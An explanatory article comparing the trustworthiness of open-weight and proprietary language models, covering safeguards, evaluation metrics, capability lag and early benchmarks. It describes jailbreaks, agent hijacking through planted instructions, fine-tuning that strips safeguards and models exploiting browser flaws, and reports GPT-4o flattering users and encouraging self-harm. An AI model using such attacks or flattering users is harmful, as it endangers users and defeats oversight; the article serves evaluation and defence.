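# How trustworthy are open-weight language models? The release surge and what comparisons with proprietary models have shown

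## What open-weight models are and how trustworthiness is measured

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's help. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that the model uses to turn input text into output text. People can use a proprietary (closed) model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Researchers usually define trustworthiness as a set of properties they can test, such as truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and robustness. Their results depend a good deal on what exactly they test, because the two kinds of model reach users in different forms.

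### Weights, services and source code

A capable model can be a fairly small download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the company's first open-weight language models since 2019. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 61 gigabytes, and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

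The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks release options in seven steps, from a secret model to a fully public one. At the first step, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The second gives them access through an app, the third through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests, and the fourth through an API that also lets customers train the model further on their own data. These four count as closed. The fifth step is open-weight release. The sixth adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

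"Open source" is therefore a stronger term than "open-weight", although the press and many developers use the two interchangeably. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not always require the data themselves, since a developer may be unable to share some of them. Few well-known releases come close to meeting this definition. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence terms and are released without training code. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, but its model card describes the training data in only one short paragraph.

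The developer of an open-weight model, or any cloud company, can host the model and sell access to it, and many users never download the weights. The name "DeepSeek-R1" can therefore refer to the weights or to a service built around them, and a reader of test results has to find out which was tested.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights through training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous training data, especially on biosecurity, and then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and bans.

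DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, describes a system of the second sort in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. V3 checks the answer against these standards, and the service then retracts the answer or lets it stand. Companies that download R1 get only the model, without this system, and DeepSeek advises them to build a similar one.

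They are free to ignore the advice. Disabling an external filter is trivial for anyone who holds the model, according to both *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Monitoring and bans don't work on a local copy because they require an account and a server that the developer controls. The developer also can't take back a bad release. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to its proprietary GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not recall and which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

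Developers usually report a model's tests and risks at release in a "system card". OpenAI called its document for gpt-oss a "model card", explaining that other people would build the systems that use the model. It warned that some of them would need to add safeguards to match the protections of its own service.

Model-level safeguards are distributed with the weights, but people who have the weights can alter them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can strengthen or remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, and the worry is about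 the few who are determined to.

### Four things that a test may examine

It follows that "testing the model" can mean at least four different things.

| Configuration | What is under test | Whose situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with its filters | Weights, hidden instructions, filters, account rules | An ordinary user of the developer's app or API |
| Hosted model without filters | Weights as the host runs them | A business customer whose host adds no filter |
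| Unmodified weights run locally | The downloaded file with the tester's own settings | A company or hobbyist who installs the model as released |
| Modified weights | The file after fine-tuning or other changes | Someone who wants the safeguards gone, or a firm that has adapted the model |

Outsiders can mostly test a proprietary model only as described in the first row, and they may not know which filters were running. The developer can test the second row. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which lets outsiders test a version of the fourth row under the developer's supervision.

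The two middle rows look alike but can give different results. A host chooses the standing instructions that precede every conversation and the settings that control how random the output is. Someone who installs the weights has to make those choices anew and may make them badly. OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss performs best only with its own message format.

Only the kind of testing in the last row of the table can assess worst-case risk. OpenAI says a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and the *Singapore Consensus* likewise ties worst-case assessment to malicious fine-tuning. What counts as a reasonable range is a matter of judgement, and a reassuring result means little if the testers did not try hard to break the model.

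### Dimensions and measures

Trustworthiness has no single measure. Truthfulness tests measure how accurate a model's statements are and how often it invents facts. Safety tests, in the narrow sense, check whether it helps with harmful acts. Fairness tests check for prejudice, and one common set, the Bias Benchmark for QA, covers nine traits, including age, disability, nationality and religion. Privacy tests check whether a model reveals personal information, and robustness tests check whether it still behaves well when attacked or given oddly phrased prompts.

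A model can do well on one dimension of trustworthiness and badly on another. Without its filter, R1 scored 96.6 out of 100 on the bias benchmark but 35.0 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. DeepSeek traced the low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property, where R1 would, for instance, write out the lyrics of a famous song. That may be a real failing, but few readers think of copyright violations when they see a low safety score.

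Four measures recur throughout the literature. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. A test of refusals needs both kinds of request, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. XSTest, another benchmark in DeepSeek's evaluation, therefore mixes harmful questions with legitimate ones. A model can also respond safely without refusing. On DeepSeek's own set of sensitive questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly answered with appropriate cautions. It rejected 3.6% of the questions, while OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4%, yet their shares of unsafe answers were close, at 10.7% for Claude and 9.0% for o1.

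The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attempts, that produce the unwanted behaviour, and its definition varies between papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the usual figure is the share of attack *goals* that testers reached, and that testers may have tried each goal once or several hundred times.

Agent hijacking is an attack on models that act on a user's behalf, reading email or web pages and using software tools. An attacker hides malicious instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The victim is the user, who in a jailbreak is normally the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by technical staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains how hijacking is scored. The agent gets a legitimate task, meets the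 planted instructions while doing it, and counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. The hijacking rate is the share of such scenarios in which the agent is hijacked. An average rate can mislead because the attacker's tasks in CAISI's tests ranged in severity from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

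Suppose, using invented figures, that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and that its developer's service has a filter that stops 90% of the harmful answers the model does give. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 200. The filter stops 180 of those answers, and 20 reach the user. The service therefore answers 2% of harmful requests, while the same model run from its weights without the filter answers 20%.

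Both figures are correct. A school or an employer using the developer's service can expect the 2% figure, while a company that installs the weights and adds nothing can expect the 20% figure. Neither applies to a copy that someone has trained not to refuse.

Comparisons become misleading when they mix these configurations, because the result depends on which version of the open-weight model is used. Suppose a proprietary service answers 5% of the same requests, again an invented figure. It looks four times safer than the bare weights, but less than half as safe as the hosted version of the open-weight model.

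This reversal occurred in DeepSeek's own tests. The company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, put them to its own models and several rivals, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, the worst result in the comparison. With the filter, it did so for 8.5%, a lower rate than any other company's model. But the filter also raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. Rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe answers fell by 16.7, so about five points of the rise came from answers the grader had considered safe.

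The gap was far wider under jailbreaks, where 85.9% of the model's answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. The filter's catch rate, *f* in the invented example, was about 66% for plain questions and 95% for jailbreaks, so a rate measured on one test can't be assumed to hold on another. These are a developer's results for models from 2024 and early 2025, and they are weak evidence about current ones. DeepSeek also couldn't turn off any filters its rivals ran, and it suspected that a filter caused many of o1's rejections.

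### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Several things, including configuration and tasks, have to match before a difference between two scores can be attributed to the models. Giving both models the same prompts is not enough, because some prompts may be misclassified. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless, so a model would lose points for appropriately answering the harmless two.

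Models' resistance to attacks is also hard to compare, because the same attack may be stronger against one model than another. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, the best existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks they developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A fixed set of old attacks may therefore make a model look more secure than it is if its developer has already prepared for them.

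The number of attempts can outweigh every other factor in a measured attack success rate. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published study had used that many responses per request for its own method but only one for a competing method, then reported success rates of 89% and 31% as evidence that its method was better. CAISI measured a milder effect in its hijacking tests, where the average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had had the same 57% chance on each independent try, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%. The lower result shows that the chance of success varied widely between tasks, and some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

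A person, or more often another model, must also judge whether each answer was harmful. These graders make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ between the models being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the grader judges about 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Their figures imply that the grader detects 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, while for the second system the rates are 90% and 30%. Since half the attacks succeed, correct detections and false alarms make up 38% and 8% of all attacks on the first system, and 45% and 15% on the second. The problem also occurs in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study whose graders often mistook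 a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that error with other models.

A comparison of open and closed models that ignores release date and size can end up comparing old models with new ones or small models with large ones. Developers train models against known attacks, so later models have an advantage on them, and the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by some months. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are equally open, and the company attributes the 20-billion-parameter model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy questions to its smaller size. Developers of proprietary models seldom publish sizes, so exact matching is often impossible, but testers can compare models of similar capability or price and state the mismatch.

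### Access and behaviour as separate findings

Because of difficulties like these, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, recommend reporting what access a model allows separately from how it behaved in tests. Whether a model's weights are public is tied to other features of its release, such as who developed it and how much the developer documents, and none of these was randomly assigned. A difference between the average open-weight model and the average proprietary one may therefore have nothing to do with the weights being public.

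Their own audit of ten models, six open-weight and four proprietary, illustrates the risk. It combined measures of capability, resistance to attack, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and privacy with two indicators of how far outsiders can check a developer's claims. The two groups differed most on those last two indicators, which measure disclosure, so a single "safety" score would make a difference in disclosure look like a difference in behaviour. In the audit's table, 13 of the 70 values are estimates, and only two of the ten models have a directly reported figure for resistance to a hundred attack attempts, so the table cannot be used as a ranking.

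Access also affects which failures people find. Researchers can attack and inspect open weights directly, which they cannot do through an API, so if an open model has more known flaws, that may partly be because it was examined more closely. Closed developers can publish internal tests that no outsider can repeat. Hosted models are also harder to retest because a provider may change the weights, instructions or filters without changing the product name. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask testers to record the date of access, and the exact version where the provider reveals it. Testers who download a model's weights can keep the file and run the same model years later.

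## Why releases have outpaced safety assessment

People now upload about 2,500 models a day to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, while a careful safety assessment of one model takes weeks. The site grew to more than two million public models in 2025, nearly doubling its earlier total, according to Hugging Face (2026). 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the company's summer survey, puts the count at 2.43 million at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later. By 28 October, Hugging Face's *Models* catalogue had 3,192,960 entries.

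These counts exaggerate how much there is to test. In the summer survey, 85.6% of the models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 models. Specialists' hand-picked selections are far smaller. Lambert and Brand (2026) study the adoption of about 1,500 mainline open models, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index, lists 817 from 270 organisations. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists only 18 key open-weight releases since the start of 2023, with four in 2023, four in 2024, six in 2025 and four in 2026 up to October. By that last count, there has hardly been a surge, but the list omits DeepSeek V4 Pro, which at least two governments thought worth testing.

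The main releases of 2025 were DeepSeek-R1 in January, Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in August. Those of 2026 were GLM-5 in February, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in the late summer, Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Of these developers, only OpenAI and Amazon are American. According to Lambert and Brand, downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025, and the gap has widened since. 华尔街见闻 reports that most US models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models.

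New versions also follow one another quickly. The research group Epoch AI lists release dates of 30 September 2025 for GLM-4.6, 22 December for GLM-4.7, 11 February 2026 for GLM-5 and 7 April for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June and the weights of GLM-5.3 on 4 September, an average of 68 days between versions. An assessment that takes three months to appear will usually describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

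### How far open-weight models trail

The capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model to match it. It matters for safety because it determines how long people have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available without monitoring or bans. Estimates vary from about two to ten months, mainly because they measure different abilities.

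The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested how well models can hack. The models attempted 70 short cybersecurity tasks, five times each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model with a similar result and counted the months between their release dates.

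Other estimates rest on indexes that combine many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises results from a general index and a cyber capabilities index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, meaning that developers cannot see the questions in the private ones.

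| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
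| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Trend across models | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Trend across models | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

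A model's measured lag depends on the test. The project page *How far behind is open-source AI?* places DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on another general index, while AISI places it five months behind on short cyber tasks. In the long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the strongest model of its time. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern, with lags of 3.4 months, four months and just under seven months. Both models fell further behind as the work became longer and more specialised. AISI treats its long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

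The gap between public and private benchmarks suggests another reason for caution. Developers can prepare for public tests, so scores on them may overstate a new model's ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, however, Epoch AI's cyber index put it six to seven months behind.

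The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Counting instead to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, gives 52 days. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have had private models at these levels earlier, which would make the lag behind the best existing model longer than any of these figures.

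It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months, for models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's average for general capability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. Casper and colleagues cite a range of 6 to 12 months from older studies, which now looks too long for general capability. Most of the recent estimates fall between three and seven months, with cyber capabilities towards the upper end. AISI warns that its cyber result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

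### How long the first assessments take

Capability scores can be published before a model's weights are. On 23 October 2026, the day Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale as a service, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported an independent score of 55 from Artificial Analysis, higher than several leading proprietary models. Assessments that bear on safety take longer, as the calendar below shows for three prominent models.

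| Model | Weights public | Outside assessment | Time since release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | AISI, cyber capabilities, late July 2026 | About 3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, several capabilities including cyber, finished 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | AISI, cyber capabilities, late July 2026 | 5–6 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index, 16 October 2026 | 42 days |
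| GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 | Epoch AI, attacks on the Firefox browser, 29 October 2026 | 55 days |

Some of these dates are uncertain by a few days. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* dates GLM-5.2 to 22 June, which would shorten CAISI's interval to 16 days. AISI published its analysis after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 but before the weights came out. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) dates the unveiling to 17 July, and Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July. Other groups may have reported on some of these models sooner.

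Three weeks to three months is quick for research of this kind but slow for anyone deciding whether to install a model, and newer models come out in the meantime. When AISI published its results on GLM-5.2, it already had Kimi K3 lined up as the next model to test. Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks a week before Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale.

The assessments are also narrow. AISI's covers only hacking, and AISI cautions readers against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's October studies of GLM-5.3 concern hacking too. In one, the model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. That is useful evidence of danger, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 invents facts, treats groups of people unequally or reveals personal data. The calendar also includes only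 models that attracted attention, so it doesn't show how long less famous ones go without assessment.

Part of the delay comes from publication. AISI internally tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but the public learned of the 6–10 month lag only from the July 2026 analysis. By then, the newest of those models was more than nine months old.

### What developers disclose

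Outside testers would have less to do if developers published thorough safety results of their own. Casper and colleagues examined how often developers do this. Using download figures collected on 15 October 2025, they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models that year, chose the most downloaded model or model family from each, and searched its technical report for five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly for open weights.

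| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways of tracing copies and their origins | 0 |

Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss included tests of tampering, defined here as fine-tuning or any other change to the weights that removes safeguards or adds harmful abilities. Six reports mention training data, most only briefly. Those on Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 give it one to three sentences, those on gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 give it a paragraph, and only IBM's report on Granite 3.3 has a section on it.

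The audit measures disclosure, and Casper and colleagues note that developers may have safeguards they didn't report. It also excludes ordinary safety tests, so DeepSeek-R1 has no entry in any of the five rows, even though DeepSeek published the results on harmful requests and jailbreaks described earlier. Casper and colleagues also left out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released for use alongside their main models, because they considered such filters too easy to disable. The finding therefore concerns tampering rather than safety testing in general. Nine of the ten developers had published nothing about how their models behave after someone has tampered with them, which is what matters most when judging the worst case for an open-weight model.

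The audit is now more than a year old, and at least one row would be different today. Moonshot offered both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service before releasing the weights, and Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Disclosure is still patchy, though. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, so without one outsiders have no stated standard to check the model against. They can't examine the training material either. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full data recipe.

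Casper and colleagues think private developers have limited commercial incentive to invest in safeguards for open-weight models, since determined users can eventually undo them. Some major developers also discourage good-faith testing by outside researchers through legal or technical obstacles.

### Copies, compression and missing information

An assessment normally covers the model as its developer released it, but many people run modified versions. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face hosted 151,448 models that others had built from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more added each day, according to the survey as quoted by Constellation Research, an analyst firm. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on Hugging Face's autumn figures, put the total above 170,000 by the end of November. At the summer rate, some 4,000 to 4,600 new Qwen derivatives appeared during the 22 days between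 the release of GLM-5.2 and the end of CAISI's assessment.

Many derivatives are quantized copies, which store each weight with less numerical precision so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware. These copies can be far more popular than the original. On the catalogue page of 28 October, DeepSeek's own upload of V4.1 Flash showed 117,000 downloads, and one quantized version showed 1.38 million. Download counts are a rough guide, since an automated system may fetch the same file many times, but a twelvefold difference is hard to dismiss. Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, so a good result for the original may not hold for a quantized copy.

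Other derivatives are made to remove safeguards. Of the 30 models trending on Hugging Face that day, four had names advertising them as uncensored or the equivalent. One generates images and the other three are language models, the most popular of which showed 1.73 million downloads. The names are the uploaders' claims and don't show how the models would score in a test. The update dates, however, indicate how little time an assessor has. One of the altered copies of V4.1 Flash was last updated just a day after DeepSeek last updated the original.

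Testing all of this by hand is infeasible, and automatic testing is difficult because models differ in design, new ones arrive constantly, and any test that involves tampering requires further training of every model tested. Even identifying a given file can be hard. Researchers can infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a platform the size of Hugging Face this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Developers could place hidden marks in a model to identify it, but these often become undetectable once someone compresses or fine-tunes the model.

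The problem is more manageable than the raw totals suggest, because downloads are concentrated and testing the few thousand most popular files would cover much of the actual use. Governments, however, are starting with the largest models, which are not the most downloaded. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small models search or sort text rather than hold conversations, so these figures overstate the mismatch between the chatbots that are tested and those that are used. Governments have good reason to start with the largest models if their concern is hacking or biological weapons, but the ordinary failings of small models, such as bias or invented facts, get less attention as a result.

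Assessors also lack information about what goes wrong in practice. The developer of a proprietary model can notice a new kind of misuse in its usage records and write a test for it. Nobody holds such records for copies running on private machines. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to study risks, weigh harms against benefits and find where an intervention would help. Companies that host open-weight models for others see only the traffic on their own services.

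### No standard test for tampering

There is no agreed procedure for testing how well an open-weight model's safeguards withstand tampering. Casper and colleagues describe two recent toolkits that run a range of such tests, but find that neither covers every way people can alter a model. Results depend heavily on choices such as the data and duration of fine-tuning. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure resistance to tampering by the number of training steps, the computing power or the human effort an attacker needs.

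Proposed defences show why outside testing is necessary. Papers that introduce tamper-resistant models often report that the safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. Examples and steps are not identical units, but Casper and colleagues regard the inventors' figures as too optimistic. They add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable training data could be a greater obstacle.

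Removing dangerous material before training seems to work better for some subjects. Several studies cited by Casper and colleagues used this method to reduce what models knew about biological threats, and the effect was harder to reverse. Yet a model that had never learned the subject could still answer questions about it if given a textbook or scientific paper. An assessor therefore has to test the model both alone and with documents and search tools, and each addition multiplies the work.

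The price of running the tests is a smaller obstacle. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But experts first had to build the simulated networks, and their labour is much harder to get quickly.

### When governments test

Government testing before release has so far centred on closed models. Under a voluntary White House framework, officials review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web writes that the framework reportedly does not yet cover open ones. CAISI and AISI both test open-weight models, but the published tests took place after release. AISI planned to start testing Kimi K3 only once its weights were public. The timing matters because developers can't recall weights. A problem found in GLM-5.2 on 8 July would already have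 been in every copy downloaded since June.

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, but Chinese rules fill only part of the gap. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, says the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Even if a Chinese model has passed demanding checks at home, a foreign hospital or bank may therefore still know little about the risks it cares about.

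### Research in general, or comparison of new releases?

Open weights make a good deal of safety research possible, which qualifies the complaint that such research lags behind open-weight models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of the work by AISI's team on model transparency also requires access to weights.

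Open-weight models can also be easier to test for dangerous abilities. AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. The non-profit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, a proprietary model, because the model kept refusing. The refusals count in Claude's favour as a safeguard, but they kept SaferAI from measuring what the model could do.

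Closed models also reach the public without being fully examined. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The main lag, then, is in the comparative safety assessment of new releases. The models that researchers study most are often not the newest or strongest. Lambert's list of open-weight models that have served research runs from Meta's OPT and LLaMA through Llama 3 to several generations of Qwen, ending with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. It doesn't include Kimi K3 or any version of GLM. A study of how refusals work inside Qwen3 may yield a method that applies to many models, and it can remain valuable for years, but a company can't use it to decide whether to choose GLM-5.3 over a proprietary service this autumn. That decision requires someone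 to test both under the same conditions, soon after release, and to repeat the work when the next version arrives about ten weeks later.

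## The first broad assessments, 2023 and 2024

Researchers made the first broad comparisons of language models' trustworthiness in 2023 and early 2024. One study examined OpenAI's models, another examined open-weight models, and a third covered both. Newer models long ago overtook the ones tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results can't help anyone choose a model in late 2026. The evidence still matters because later papers repeat the studies' conclusions, above all that proprietary models are more trustworthy.

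### DecodingTrust and OpenAI's models

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight "perspectives". Five were toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and machine ethics (the ability to recognise immoral acts). The other three were robustness to deliberately altered text, to unfamiliar styles and topics, and to misleading examples in the prompt. The study used fixed versions of both models from March 2023 and ran many of the tests under both ordinary and hostile instructions.

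The hostile instructions made both models' results much worse. In the toxicity test, each model continued each text 25 times, and Wang and colleagues measured the share of texts with at least one toxic continuation. With harmless texts and ordinary instructions, the share was 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4. Under hostile instructions, it rose to 99% and 100%. On stereotypes, both models scored 99 out of 100 under ordinary instructions, but when the instructions pushed them towards bias, GPT-3.5 fell to 64 and GPT-4 to 40. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to mislead, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be because it follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones.

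*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes this as one of the first holistic evaluation protocols for proprietary models. The protocol left open-weight models largely unstudied. A later version of its paper scores six of them in an appendix, but all are small, with about seven billion parameters each.

Even so, in the appendix Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat came first on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness, and one of the OpenAI models came first on each of the other four. Llama 2's advantage on toxicity came almost entirely from the hostile instructions, under which it scored 79 to 82 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 5 to 9. With ordinary instructions, the two models were fairly close.

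Llama 2 scored a perfect 100 on fairness, but a model could do that by giving everybody the same answer. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the score depended on how far the predictions differed between groups, regardless of their accuracy. Four of the six open-weight models scored 100, against 64 for GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues warn that a high score here also indicates weaker prediction.

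### Nineteen open-weight models under attack

In *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 19 versions of open-weight models from five families (Vicuna, MPT, Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They did not modify the weights, reasoning that developers can't control what happens to a model after release but can make the released version as trustworthy as possible.

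Their attack was to place misleading examples in the prompt. For six of the eight aspects, they also tried the most effective prompts from DecodingTrust, shown below as "earlier prompts". The success rates are averages over all 19 versions.

| Aspect | Dataset and number of items | What counted as success for the attacker | Earlier prompts | Misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, about 1,200 | Toxicity score of the output | 30% | 64% |
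| Stereotypes | DecodingTrust statements, 1,152 | Agreeing with a stereotype | 57% | 99.9% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, 1,816 | Calling an immoral act "not wrong" | 69% | 96% |
| Hallucination | HaluEval, 1,000 | Choosing an invented answer over the correct one | – | 51% |
| Fairness | Adult, 100 | Wrongly predicting a person's income | 40% | 60% |
| Sycophancy | False sums, 2,500 | Agreeing that a false sum is correct | – | 99.9% |
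| Privacy | DecodingTrust personal details, 1,800 | Revealing a detail given earlier in the prompt | 97% | 99.8% |
| Robustness | SNLI-CAD, 800 | Misjudging whether one sentence follows from another | 40% | 97% |

Across the six aspects that both attacks covered, the earlier prompts averaged 56% and the misleading examples averaged 86%. The open-weight models of 2023 were evidently highly vulnerable to this kind of attack, but several individual figures need careful reading.

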